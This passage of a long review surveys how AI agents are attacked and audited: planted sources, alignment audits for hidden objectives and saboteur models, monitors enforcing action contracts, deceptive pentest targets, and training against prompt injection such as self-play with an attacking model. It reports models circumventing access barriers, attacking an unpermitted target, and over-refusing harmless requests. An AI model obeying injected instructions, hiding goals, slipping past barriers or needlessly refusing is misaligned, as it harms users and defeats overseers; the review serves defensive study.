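Defences applied before or after the research reduced failures but didn't eliminate them. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* recommends checking evidence when it first enters the agent's notes and again when the agent writes its conclusions. Otherwise, an unchecked claim in the notes could later be treated as established fact, as a guess about a malware sample can.

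The planted documents stated their false conclusions in words. Altered data could be harder to recognise, because a table with a few changed numbers may contain no claim for the agent to question. To detect the changes, the agent would need a second measurement from an independent source or a statistical sign of tampering. An agent's performance on false documents is therefore a poor predictor of its performance on altered data.

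Published research can also mislead an agent without anyone intending it. Journals have tended to publish positive results more readily than failures, and *Dead Science Walking* (2026) argues that AI systems for research will inherit this bias. Its example is *ego depletion*, the idea in psychology that using self-control leaves a person with less of it. An agent that retrieved only the earlier literature would find the original claim, many supporting experiments and review articles that treated the effect as real. It would miss a large 2016 study in which many laboratories repeated the experiment and found little support for the effect.

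The paper also warns of "replication laundering", in which one AI system makes a claim, another cites it as evidence, and the claim later reappears as though someone had confirmed it. The paper argues that this could happen but has no experiment showing how often it does. The risk is plausible because AI malware analysts have made the same kind of error. Grouping claims by origin could help here too.

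### Agents that audit other models

An *alignment audit* is a systematic search for hidden or unintended goals and behaviours in an AI model. The model being studied replies to the investigator, as a bargaining partner does. Researchers practise on models they have given a hidden behaviour, so they can tell whether the auditor found it.

Human teams audited models before AI agents did. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an exercise in which the company gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams, who didn't know what it was, to investigate. Three of them found it. Such exercises take many hours of skilled work, and nobody can repeat one after learning the answer.

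Agents can repeat an audit from the same starting point as often as researchers like. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, introduced three auditing agents. The first, an investigator, attempted the same audit as the human teams by talking to the model, searching its training data and using tools to examine its internal workings. A single investigator found the hidden objective 13% of the time. It tended to settle on an early theory and stop considering others. Running many investigators in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42%.

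The second agent built tests for a behaviour a researcher had specified. In 88% of runs, its test correctly distinguished a model with the behaviour from one without it. The third held hundreds of conversations with a model to look for anything worrying, and uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours. The third agent reduced the human work but didn't replace it, because a person then had to read the many suspicious conversations it collected.

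The investigator's results may overstate its ability, because Anthropic had also used the puzzle while developing the agent. The agents sometimes lost track of a long investigation in ways that a person wouldn't. Planted behaviours may differ from any that arise by accident in real models.

### Why better tools didn't always help the auditors

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) broadened the test to 56 models. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring one country's interests, and does not reveal it when asked directly. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 audited each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It listed ten suspicions at the end of each audit and succeeded if any of them was right, which is a generous standard because in practice someone would have to follow up all ten.

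The agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits when it used only ordinary conversation. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having a second model write many varied prompts for the model under audit. Tools that examine a model's internal workings helped with some targets but did less well overall.

The results depended heavily on the target model. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the agent easily found behaviours that show up in nearly every reply, such as flattery, but often missed those that appear only in particular circumstances, because it never happened to create those circumstances. Averaged over all the tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest. Nobody knows which group a real model with a hidden goal would resemble, so neither rate can be used to predict how often the agent would succeed on such a model.

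The agent failed to use good evidence from some tools. In two-thirds of the audits that offered one useful tool, the agent never used it. In others, it saw a clear description of the behaviour but misinterpreted it. For example, when a model grew increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, the agent thought the model was merely eager to please.

Other tools misled the agent. One was meant to make the target more honest, but the target then often confessed to faults it didn't have. The agent pursued these false confessions, and its success rate fell to 22.3%. Summaries from another auditing program lowered the rate only slightly, to 30.9%. Agents given the summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them, and half of the agents with summaries used their questions to test the theories in them. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that more capable agents may make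 better use of their tools.

The models in *AuditBench* withhold the truth about themselves, but the benchmark doesn't test a model that deliberately gives its auditor false leads. The damage done by accidental false confessions suggests this tactic could work. The benchmark's success rate also doesn't measure how often an agent would accuse a model that isn't hiding anything.

A smaller study did check for false accusations. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person and an auditing agent work together to examine five models. Three had been given a tendency to sabotage Anthropic's work, and two were harmless. The pair identified all three saboteurs and cleared both harmless models. Anthropic concludes that its audits would probably detect a current Claude model that was openly trying to sabotage the company. But the saboteurs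 in this test did not try to hide, so the result is only weak evidence about whether audits would catch a model that did.

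## The threat models compared

The adversaries described so far all shape something an agent has to read, but they differ in how much of it they control, what they learn about the agent, how often they can try, and what they hope to gain. The table describes the typical adversary of each kind, though a particular one may have more or less power.

| Object, and who shapes it | What they control | What they see of the agent | Tries | What they want | Is the influence legitimate? |
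|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server under an authorised test: an intruder or anyone who can write to it | From one text field to every reply | Up to every request | Many per test | Control of the operator's machine, stolen secrets, a wrong report | No |
| Network under attack: its defender | Decoys and replies | Requests that reach the network | Many per attack | A halt, wasted budget, an alarm, sometimes the intruder's key | Yes on the defender's own system; hacking back is disputed |
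| Malware sample: its author | The whole file | Usually nothing, sometimes the verdict | One per version, after private practice | A wrong verdict or a halt | No |
| Code library: someone who can change it | Code and documentation | Usually nothing | One per version | Control of the machine, stolen secrets | No |
| Server logs: any visitor | Text that the software copies into the log | Little | One per visit | A harmful repair | No |
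| Negotiation: the other party | Its own messages | Every offer and argument | Many per negotiation | A better deal, the agent's private limit | Pressure yes, lies disputed, injection no |
| Manuscript: its authors | The whole manuscript | The review, afterwards | One per submission, after private practice | A good review | Persuasion yes, hidden instructions no |
| Sources for a research agent: anyone who can publish them | Some of the documents | Usually nothing | One per document | A false conclusion | Honest argument yes, fabrication no |

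Models under audit don't fit this table easily. Their replies can mislead an auditor, but no outside party writes them, and in the published experiments the researchers planted the hidden behaviour themselves.

Whether an influence is legitimate depends on more than the technique. Dishonest authors and ICML's organisers both hid instructions in manuscripts, but the authors wanted better reviews and the organisers wanted to enforce a rule.

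### Fixed samples and live opponents

A malware author normally finishes the file before anyone analyses it. If the agent starts to suspect that the file is deceptive, the author can't see this or replace the file with a more convincing one. Golinelli and colleagues also used fixed traps, and they note that an adaptive attacker would have changed their results.

A live server can respond to what the agent does. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini and colleagues describe AgentSnare, a defence that adds fake files and services during an attack, chosen according to what the agent has done so far. A negotiator can also seek information, as the entry in the MIT competition did when it asked opponents for their private limits. Against opponents like these, an agent has to consider what its own requests and offers reveal, which matters much less when it reads a finished file.

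A fixed sample doesn't limit its author to one attempt, however. The author can try the file on popular models in private and release many versions. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

GPT-5, for example, sold at a loss in 0.5% of the coffee-bean negotiations. At that rate, an opponent with 200 independent tries would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and an opponent who repeats whatever worked could do better. A low success rate is therefore more reassuring for someone making a single purchase than for a company whose agent handles thousands of supplier deals.

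An adversary may need to know very little about the agent. In their audit of testing systems, Pasquini and colleagues assumed an attacker who controlled only the target and knew nothing in advance about the operator or the agent. The attack still worked in nearly every run, because the agent had to interact with the target to do its job.

Zhan and colleagues judge it easiest to get material in front of an agent that chooses outside tools by reading their descriptions, or that searches collections to which the public can contribute. They rate web search as a moderate risk and closed systems with a fixed set of data services as a lower one.

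An operator also has to know what the adversary wants, because a protection against theft may not prevent a false report. According to *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026), CHeaT, one of the network defences, makes an attacking agent follow false leads, waste its budget and report incorrect findings. The agent can do all of this without taking any action its operator has forbidden.

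### A contract for the agent's actions

*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) assumes that the system under test may be hostile. The adversary controls that system, can serve any content and adapts to the agent. It tries to make the agent act outside its authorised scope or leak its findings.

In the first threat model, the adversary sees everything the agent does, including its tool calls and their timing. The agent can't keep its dealings with the target secret, but software can still stop it from acting out of scope. In the second, the adversary can plant content but sees only part of the agent's activity, and software can also enforce rules about who receives the findings.

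The software that does this is a *monitor*, a program outside the model that allows or denies each proposed action. Its rules form an *alignment contract*, which the operator writes before the test. The monitor allows an action only if it passes five checks:

1. The action's target is within the contract's scope.
2. The contract allows this type of action.
3. The contract does not forbid the action. A prohibition overrides a permission.
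4. The action keeps the total use of every limited resource within budget.
5. Any data that the action is declared to disclose goes to an authorised recipient.

Only the budget check depends on what the agent has already done. If the agent has carried out actions *e*₁ to *e*ₙ and proposes a new action *e*, the monitor adds up their costs *c* for each resource and compares the total with the limit *B*:

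*c*(*e*₁) + … + *c*(*e*ₙ) + *c*(*e*) ≤ *B*

### A redirect to another domain

David and colleagues illustrate the contract with a security firm that uses an agent to test a client's website. The agent may test any subdomain of the client's domain, using only GET requests, which fetch a page, and HEAD requests, which fetch only the technical details sent with a page. It may make up to 10,000 requests, but it may not access local files or start programs. It may send reports only to the operator's dashboard.

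The agent then proposes six requests.

| Proposed request | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| GET to a subdomain of the client's domain | Allowed | Passes every check |
| HEAD to another subdomain | Allowed | Passes every check |
| GET to a subdomain, which replies with a redirect | Allowed | The requested address is in scope |
| GET to the redirect's destination, on a different domain | Denied | Out of scope |
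| POST to a subdomain, carrying a test attack on the login | Denied | The contract doesn't allow POST |
| GET to an outsider's address, carrying the findings | Denied | Out of scope, and an unauthorised recipient |

The agent has to make a new request to follow the redirect, so the monitor checks the new destination. It does this whether the adversary fooled the model, the model made a mistake, or the model had a sensible reason to follow the link. The same is true of the last request, which the agent proposed because a page on the client's site contained an injected instruction to send its findings elsewhere.

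Each request adds 1 to the total. The monitor allows the 10,000th request and denies the next one.

These denials can also limit the test. An agent that may not send POST requests can't fully test a login form that relies on them. The redirect's destination has a name similar to the client's, so it may belong to the client too. If it does, the agent misses part of the site until the operator extends the contract.

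### What the theorem guarantees

Let *P* be any finite sequence of actions that the agent proposes, and let Run(*P*) be the actions that the monitor lets through under contract *C*. David and colleagues prove that

Run(*P*) ⊨ *C*

which means that every action in Run(*P*) complied with the contract when the agent took it. The proof goes through the sequence one action at a time. At the start the agent has done nothing, so it has broken no rule. A denied action adds nothing to the record, and the monitor adds an action only after it has passed all five checks. David and colleagues verified the proof with Lean, a proof-checking program.

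The proof does not depend on how the model chooses its actions, so the result holds even if an adversary controls the model completely. Noumi and colleagues made a similar argument about scope and also want budgets enforced outside the model. The contract adds checks on action type and disclosure.

The proof is short because it makes the demanding assumption that every effect the contract covers passes through the monitor before it happens. In the website example, these effects are network requests, file access and starting programs. If any software can open a connection without going through the monitor, the guarantee no longer covers the system.

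Meeting this assumption takes careful engineering. Encryption hides the type of a web request from the operating system, so a monitor there can't distinguish GET from POST. The monitor has to check requests before they are encrypted, for instance in the agent's browser or in a web proxy that handles all its traffic. A hostile program on the worker could bypass the guardrails of seven audited testing systems, so the theorem would not have applied to them.

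An operator who approves every tool in advance still needs a monitor, because no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will ever attempt a forbidden action. David and colleagues derive this from the halting problem, the result that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program will eventually stop. A tool the agent acquires during a test therefore has to run where the monitor can check its actions as they happen.

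David and colleagues specify the monitor but don't build one. They leave open how much useful testing an agent could still do under a strict contract.

### The content of permitted requests

The monitor in the website example has access to a request's destination, type and size, but not its content or even which page on the site the agent is requesting. A misled agent could therefore include a secret in an ordinary request to the client's server, and an adversary who controls the server could read it. The disclosure check would catch this only if other software had already recognised the secret and declared it to the monitor.

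The same gap affects actions on the site. On a badly built website, a GET request might delete a record, and this monitor couldn't tell it apart from one that only reads the record. An agent could also leak information through the timing of its requests, which the basic contract doesn't restrict. David and colleagues recommend adding a layer that inspects content, but they don't claim a guarantee for it because an adversary may be able to fool it.

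*Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) describes the same difficulty for agents in general. Fixed connection rules can stop an agent from reaching an unapproved recipient, but not from sharing too much with an approved one. The paper proposes translating rules about appropriate sharing into checks that the agent can't bypass.

### Badly written contracts

The monitor enforces the contract as written, which may not be what the operator meant. For example, "all subdomains" can include one that points to another company's servers or to a private address inside the client's network. Many sites also load scripts and images from other companies. If the contract leaves those companies out, parts of the site may not work during the test. If it includes them without further restrictions, the agent may attack a company that never agreed to a test.

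Other monitoring systems have the same limit. *Faramesh* (2026) explicitly does not guarantee that the policy is correct. When a model turns written rules into a formal policy, the policy's correctness depends on the translation. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), existing systems usually leave this translation to a model without validating the result.

Some rules are also hard to write because an action can look harmless until later. *Kairos* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that follows an online guide to set up a coding project. One step in the guide is to add a small program that runs whenever the agent saves a version of the code. Many legitimate guides include the same step, so a rule against it would block ordinary work.

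The monitor lets the agent continue on a temporary copy of the project. When the added program runs and tries to send out a private key, the policy blocks the transfer. Based on this evidence, a second model discards the program before it reaches the real project.

On AgentDojo, a widely used test of prompt injection, the system reduced successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7% and completed about as many harmless tasks as an unprotected agent. A strict version that refused everything the policy couldn't approve was no more secure and completed only 42.7% of the harmless tasks. Delaying uncertain decisions therefore prevented much of the loss of harmless tasks that an incomplete policy would cause. The method works for changes that the monitor can hold back, but a request still requires a decision before it goes out if the agent needs the answer immediately.

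### Permitted actions can lead to a wrong conclusion

An agent can stay within its contract and still reach a false conclusion. *ATOBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this using a practice web shop with known weaknesses. The shop carried out each of the agent's requests normally, but software between the two altered some replies before the agent saw them.

Five models each faced three deceptions, with 15 pairs of runs for each combination, one run in each pair with the original replies and one with the altered replies. A run counted as a success if the agent found the weakness, reported it and had evidence for the report.

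| Weakness | How the replies changed | Success with original replies | Success with altered replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | Every recognised successful attack appeared to fail | 44.0% | 0% |
| Access to another customer's basket | The first two such baskets appeared to be the agent's own | 45.3% | 40.0% |
| Password data in a login token | The data was missing from the first token | 84.0% | 58.7% |

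All five models fell to 0% on SQL injection, although the weakness was still there and other requests could have revealed it. The agents kept working, taking a median of 14 more actions than in the paired runs. In 19 of the 75 deceived runs they tried a different approach, but none of these attempts found the missing evidence. Doubling the time limit in a separate set of 18 pairs didn't help.

SQL injection may not be the easiest weakness to hide, because the deception used to hide it applied to every recognised attack, while the other deceptions stopped after one or two replies and left the agent a simple way to recover. The agents also had a limited number of tool calls. The experiment still shows that a target can prevent a correct finding without making the agent do anything forbidden. A contract that permitted the test requests would not have blocked them.

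The same problem affects malware analysis. Suppose a contract allows an agent to read a file and send a report to the operator. The agent examines a harmless file and a malicious one with a convincing false identity, and it calls both benign. Both times, the monitor records a permitted read and a permitted report. Any rule based on those events has to allow both reports or block both, although only one is correct. Letting the monitor read the reports wouldn't help, because both contain the same verdict. The monitor would have to determine whether each file was malicious, which is the task the operator gave the agent.

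### One bit is enough for a false verdict

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that protects agents by tracking where data came from. The system labels data as trusted or untrusted and can block consequential actions that untrusted data has influenced. When the agent needs a fact from an untrusted document, a separate model with no tools can read the document and return only yes or no, so the document has at most one bit of influence on what the agent does next.

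This works well against injected commands, because a yes or no can't carry a new instruction. But a simple malware verdict is also a yes or no, so the malware's author only needs to change that one answer. A stricter rule against any conclusion influenced by untrusted data would block every verdict, since the agent has to base its judgment on the file.

Costa and colleagues normally treat replies to the user as inconsequential, though they note that a policy can check them too. Hempel and colleagues exclude harm that comes from the agent's written response alone. These boundaries are reasonable for systems meant to stop unauthorised actions. But when an agent analyses malware or reviews a manuscript, the operator wants the written response itself, and the adversary may only need to change that response.

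A contract also can't make the agent finish its work. If a refusal trigger stops an analysis at the start, the record is fully compliant, because the agent has done nothing that breaks a rule. David and colleagues give the example of a requirement that the agent eventually find a vulnerability. A monitor can't enforce this requirement, because at any point the agent might still succeed.

### Why a price limit doesn't make a price fair

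Limits offer more protection in a negotiation, where software can block any deal that would lose money. But in the coffee-bean market, where a bean is worth $8 to the buyer and $4 to the seller, a limit of $8 would still let the buyer pay $7.99, which gives the seller all but one cent of the $4 surplus.

The buyer's operator could lower the limit to $6, which would guarantee the buyer at least half the surplus on any deal. But the operator doesn't know the seller's cost. If it were $6.50 instead of $4, the same limit would block every deal, including a sale at $7.25 that would give each side 75 cents. A fixed limit can't guarantee an even split without losing some worthwhile deals, because the even split depends on the seller's private cost.

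An operator can still use a monitor to limit the damage from a wrong conclusion. For example, when an agent judges a quarantined file benign, a company could block its release until a separate check confirms the verdict. The release is an action, so a monitor can enforce this rule even though it can't detect a wrong verdict. To make the verdict itself more reliable, the operator has to check the evidence behind it, as RARE-Guard does when it counts three reports of the same string as one.

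## Training agents for hostile objects

A monitor limits what a deceived agent can do, but it doesn't make the agent harder to deceive. Developers try to do that through training, which adjusts the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it responds. Most published methods teach a model to disregard instructions from people who have no authority to give them.

### Ranking the sources of instruction

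Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, argued that models were easy to hijack because they often gave a stranger's text the same priority as the developer's instructions. Their solution, developed at OpenAI, gives the developer's system message the highest priority, followed by the user's messages and then the results of tools such as a web search.

The researchers taught GPT-3.5 Turbo this ranking by example. For compatible instructions, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and placed the parts at different levels of the ranking. The model learned to answer as it would have answered the whole request. For conflicting instructions, it learned to answer as though it had never seen the lower-ranked one. For web browsing, another model planted instructions in search results, and GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to give the same answer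 it would have given without them.

The training improved resistance on all the main tests, by up to 63%, and also helped against kinds of attack it hadn't covered. But the model refused more harmless requests in two tests designed to provoke that mistake.

OpenAI later ranked its own instructions above the developer's. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the ranking as an exact rule. Let *B*₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let *C*ᵢ be the responses that satisfy the instructions from source *i*, counting down from the highest-ranked source. The responses still allowed after source *i* are

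*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ, or just *B*ᵢ₋₁ if the two sets have no response in common

Suppose the system message forbids the model to reveal a PIN and the user asks for an answer in Spanish. The allowed responses are then those in Spanish that don't contain the PIN. If a web page contains a request for the PIN, no allowed response would fulfill that request, so the model ignores it.

The rule works only if the software labels each source correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that this training gives more influence to any text with a privileged label, including text that got the label by mistake. One published attack forges such labels inside a tool's output.

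### Training against the attacker's best response

A model that learns from a fixed set of attacks may remain vulnerable to others. In *adversarial training*, developers search for attacks that work on the current model and train it on those. Madry and colleagues applied the idea to image recognition in 2017. For an agent, the aim is to find the weights *θ* that minimise

*J*(*θ*) = Eₓ [ maxₐ *L*(*θ*, *x*, *a*) ]

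Here *x* is a task, such as summarising an email, and *a* is an attack that the adversary could place in the material for that task. The loss *L* is high when the agent obeys the attack or fails the user's task. maxₐ selects the attack with the highest loss, which is the attacker's best response to an agent with weights *θ*. Eₓ is the average over all tasks.

Suppose an attacker has three attacks, which succeed 2%, 10% and 60% of the time. Training targets the 60% attack because it sets the maximum success rate. If that attack's success rate falls to 5%, the 10% attack becomes the new target.

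Nobody can calculate the maximum because there are far too many possible texts. Developers instead train the model against the strongest attacks they can find, so it may still fail against a better attacker.

*PIPETTE* (2026) lists four ways to train on the attacks once a developer has them:

- In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates correct responses.
- In preference training, it learns to favour a correct response over a hijacked one.
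- In distillation, it learns from a teacher model that reads a clean version of the same material.
- In reinforcement learning, it tries the task itself and earns a reward for finishing without obeying the attack.

### Google's results with Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, describes how the company built its training examples. The researchers first wrote varied conversations in which a model used tools such as email. They then ran automated attacks to find planted text that made the model disclose private information. To get a correct response to each attack, they added a warning to the prompt and kept only answers that ignored the attack and completed the user's task. They removed the warning from the prompts before training Gemini 2.5 on these answers, and also trained the model with reinforcement learning.

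The researchers then tried to extract a user's passport number with new attacks adapted to each model. The training had covered the email tool but not the calendar tool.

| Tool and attack method | Success against Gemini 2.0 | Success against Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Email, TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
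| Calendar, Actor Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

The attacks' average success rate fell from 89% to 42%. Training worked best against Beam Search, which produces random-looking text, and less well against the two methods that produce ordinary sentences. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training, because Gemini 2.5 was also more capable. The researchers suspect that its greater capability made attacks in ordinary language harder to stop, since a model that follows instructions better may also follow an attacker's instructions better.

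Attacks developed against Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time on that model but only 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5, and the researchers say this figure alone would have led them to overestimate the improvement. They call adversarial training necessary but not sufficient. Adding a warning to Gemini 2.5's prompt cut the highest success rate in the table from 94.6% to 6.2%. But the warning told the model not to reveal private information, which would be a problem for a user who wanted the agent to share some.

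### Reinforcement learning against automated attackers

An automated attacker can also keep producing new attacks while the agent trains. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes one built to attack the company's browser agent. The attacker tests an injection in a simulator, reads the agent's reasoning and actions, and revises the injection before submitting it. In one case, it wrote an email that made the agent send the user's resignation to their chief executive instead of drafting an out-of-office reply. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against such attacks and released it to all Atlas users, but published no figures comparing it with the previous version.

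Guo and colleagues provide a clearer comparison because they tested the same model, GPT-5-Mini, with and without the training. Their tasks contain rules that a short program can check, such as never revealing a PIN. An attacker model tries to make GPT-5-Mini break the rule, learns whether it succeeded and tries again, up to a limit. GPT-5-Mini then faces the final attack and earns a reward if it follows the rule.

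The training raised the model's average resistance to attacks across 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. On an internal test of injections against agents, resistance rose from 44% to 100%, though those attacks did not adapt to the model. Paid human attackers, who could adapt, succeeded in 36.2% of their tasks before the training and 11.7% after it. Adding a second model to check the responses reduced this to 7.1%. The training also made the model's answers to ordinary questions worse. They beat those of an older OpenAI model 66% of the time, down from 71%. When a new attacker was trained against the finished model, the attacker's success rate gradually rose.

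Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.5 with reinforcement learning on simulated web pages that contained prompt injections, rewarding it for identifying the malicious instructions and refusing to follow them. An adaptive attacker succeeded in 8.0% of attempts against Opus 4.5, compared with 13.8% against Claude Sonnet 4.5. With the company's improved safeguards, which include scanners for suspicious content, the rates were 1.4% and 1.9%. The safeguards made a larger difference than the choice of model. The two models also differ in other ways, so the gap between them may not be due to this training alone.

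InfoQ (2026) reports Anthropic's position that training can influence an agent's behaviour but doesn't guarantee it, while limits on files, networks and running programs set the hard boundary on what the agent can do.

### Self-play between attackers and defenders

In *self-play*, the attacker and the defender both learn. OpenAI used it to create GPT-Red, an attacking model that Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe as the product of the largest published safety training run. Each round has five steps:

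1. The software chooses a task, a defending model and a place where an outsider could write, such as the body of an email. It also gives the attacker a goal, such as stealing a key.
2. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the defender and revises it.
3. The software rejects the attack if it breaks the limits on what an outsider could change.
4. The defender encounters the final attack while doing its task.
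5. The attacker earns a reward for reaching its goal, and the defender for resisting the attack and completing the task. The software updates both models.

With a single defender, attackers tended to settle on a narrow class of attacks, so OpenAI used many defenders with different weaknesses. *CoER* (2026) also varies the opponents by training each side against current and earlier versions of the other.

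GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), a shorter account of the project. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. One of the strongest kinds of attack imitates the model's own reasoning, so that the model treats the attacker's plan as its own. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks, and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%.

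GPT-5.6's resistance ranged from just over 50% to 89% on several harder tests, which included tasks and attacks that OpenAI had kept out of training. The model had therefore learned more than a list of known attacks, but it was far from immune to new ones.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra, the next major model, raised resistance to injections in third-party content from 96.23% to 99.79%. OpenAI measured this with its own automated attackers, which belong to the same programme as its training. A test by the outside company Gray Swan is better evidence, because it used 1,810 attacks from public competitions and allowed repeated attempts, which a persistent opponent would make. Within 15 attempts, at least one attack succeeded in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had safeguards switched on, so training may not explain the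 whole difference.

### Self-play in negotiation

A negotiating agent can't ignore what its opponent writes. It can instead be trained through self-play, with each side rewarded for the surplus it obtains. Wang and colleagues suggest training agents against opponents that keep improving, but so far they have changed only the agents' prompts.

The approach has a clear advantage over training against injections because it gives the agent a reason to resist both false spending caps and forged system messages. Believing either one reduces the agent's surplus.

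Rewarding an agent for profit is risky, though. That reward led the opponents in Wang and colleagues' work to make false claims, and an agent trained on it might learn to lie as well as to resist lies. The agent might also learn the habits of one opponent, as GPT-Red's early versions did with a single defender, or become so suspicious that it turns down honest offers.

GPT-Red has already persuaded an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents by pretending its message came from an administrator. Ordinary software could have prevented this by checking the sender's identity.

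### Ignoring an instruction and doubting a claim

Most of the training described above doesn't directly teach an agent to doubt false evidence. A forged log entry that marks a fault as fixed contains no instruction, so under Guo and colleagues' rule it doesn't limit the allowed responses. A model can follow the ranking perfectly and still believe the entry.

The training examples have the same gap. In the 2024 work, Wallace and colleagues taught the model to give the answer it would have given without the planted text. Google trained on answers that completed the original task, and in distillation the teacher model reads clean material. All three methods require an honest version of the material. A malware sample has no such version, and an agent that ignored the file would have nothing to analyse.

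GPT-Red's training also places limits on the attacker that may not apply to a hostile object. The attacker can change only one tool response or a small set of unprivileged files. If it replaces an image, the new image must preserve the facts that the user's task requires. These limits are realistic for a stranger who plants text in an email or on a web page. But a hostile server can control every reply, and its owner may falsify the very facts that the task requires. Wallace and colleagues also give examples of injections that aim for actions, such as stealing data or running untrusted code, rather than false conclusions.

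Other recent methods still focus on conflicting instructions. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trains models on a five-level ranking of instructions and accounts for the severity of each violation. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) creates examples from pairs of text-processing instructions and runs code to produce the response to each.

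Some of what these methods teach should still carry over. In one 2024 test, a model asked to translate a text into Spanish translated a planted order instead of obeying it. A malware analyst's agent should likewise treat a planted order as content to report. Training may also make a model warier of false stories that lead to a harmful action. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which manipulates people with believable lies. Some of GPT-Red's attacks do too. One falsely reported that a coding project lacked a required step. GPT-5.5 added the step, which would have installed a malicious package, while GPT-5.6 ran its own checks instead.

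That attack, however, still included an instruction to the agent. The believable server in Pasquini and colleagues' audit of penetration-testing agents and the false identity in *ALIBI* both deceived models without instructing them to do anything.

None of the training methods published in these papers specifically addresses adversarial objects. None rewards an agent for reaching the right conclusion about an object whose author controls all of it. Training for negotiation would come closest, but Wang and colleagues have only proposed it.

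### Refusals that an adversary can set off

Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, which can conflict with training against injections. Wallace and colleagues' GPT-Red project includes both. It rewards the model for refusing or answering safely when a user asks for help with malware, and for continuing its task when a third party plants text in the model's material. Both kinds of training apply to a fake request for weapons in a malicious file, like the one in the Hades malware. The agent should continue because the user didn't write the request, but it has learned to refuse requests on that subject. Tracebit's triggers exploit the same conflict to stop intruders.

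A model that ranks its sources well should handle some of these triggers, since text in a file has the lowest rank. But providers also use safeguards outside the model. OpenAI combines trained refusals with separate safety classifiers and later checks for abuse. If a separate system withholds an answer, as happened in Cohen's test of a malicious package, training the model better can't release it.

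Guo and colleagues measured how easily training can make a model refuse too much. Some of their tasks contained harmless requests that looked forbidden, and the model lost its reward if it refused them. When the researchers left these tasks out, average resistance to attacks rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the model's score for handling harmless requests fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and its helpfulness score on a safety test fell from 77.3% to 61.3%. A developer who measured only resistance would have chosen the version that refused more, which could be worse for an operator who needs suspicious files analysed.

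A similar problem arises with warnings. OpenAI tested whether its models respected barriers in a workplace, such as a message that denied access. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around them in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%, a clear improvement when the barrier is genuine. But a hostile server can display the same message to stop an authorised test, much as the Gaslight malware uses false error messages. An agent is easy to stop if it always obeys such messages, but may break real rules if it routinely disregards them. It can't tell from the message alone whether to obey, so it needs to know from its operator what it may do.

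### Models with fewer refusals for vetted users

A provider can offer vetted security workers a model that refuses fewer requests, an arrangement known as trusted access. They might need one for work like OpenAI's own research, in which Guo and colleagues tested GPT-5-Mini's defences using a version of GPT-5 from which they had removed the safety guardrails. Security teams outside the laboratories do similar work, and Noumi and colleagues found that a provider's new filter can interrupt it.

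Different rules for different users are technically possible. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. This adjustment tightens restrictions rather than loosening them as trusted access does, so a legitimate tester whose work looks suspicious could face even more refusals.

The same documents also contain strong reasons for caution. OpenAI rates Astra's hacking ability as "Critical", meaning that with the right tools and access, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A dishonest customer, or a thief using a stolen account, could do serious damage with a version that rarely refused. For this kind of reason, OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases.

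Fewer safeguards can also create risks for an honest operator. In a test on very difficult hacking tasks, OpenAI planted an extra target that the models had no permission to attack in the surrounding test system. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on this target in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, though OpenAI cautions that this doesn't show how the model would behave elsewhere. Refusals can also protect the operator's secrets, as when Claude models in the *AgentTrap* experiment declined to give a honeypot their access keys.

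The case for trusted access is strongest for work such as malware analysis, where an agent can work in an isolated environment without keys or a network connection. A refusal there often helps only the malware's author, and the isolation limits the harm if the model makes a mistake. The case is weaker for agents that attack live systems, because the model's willingness to stop is one of the few protections for everyone else on the network. Fewer refusals also would not help an agent recognise a false identity in a file or a forged entry in a log.

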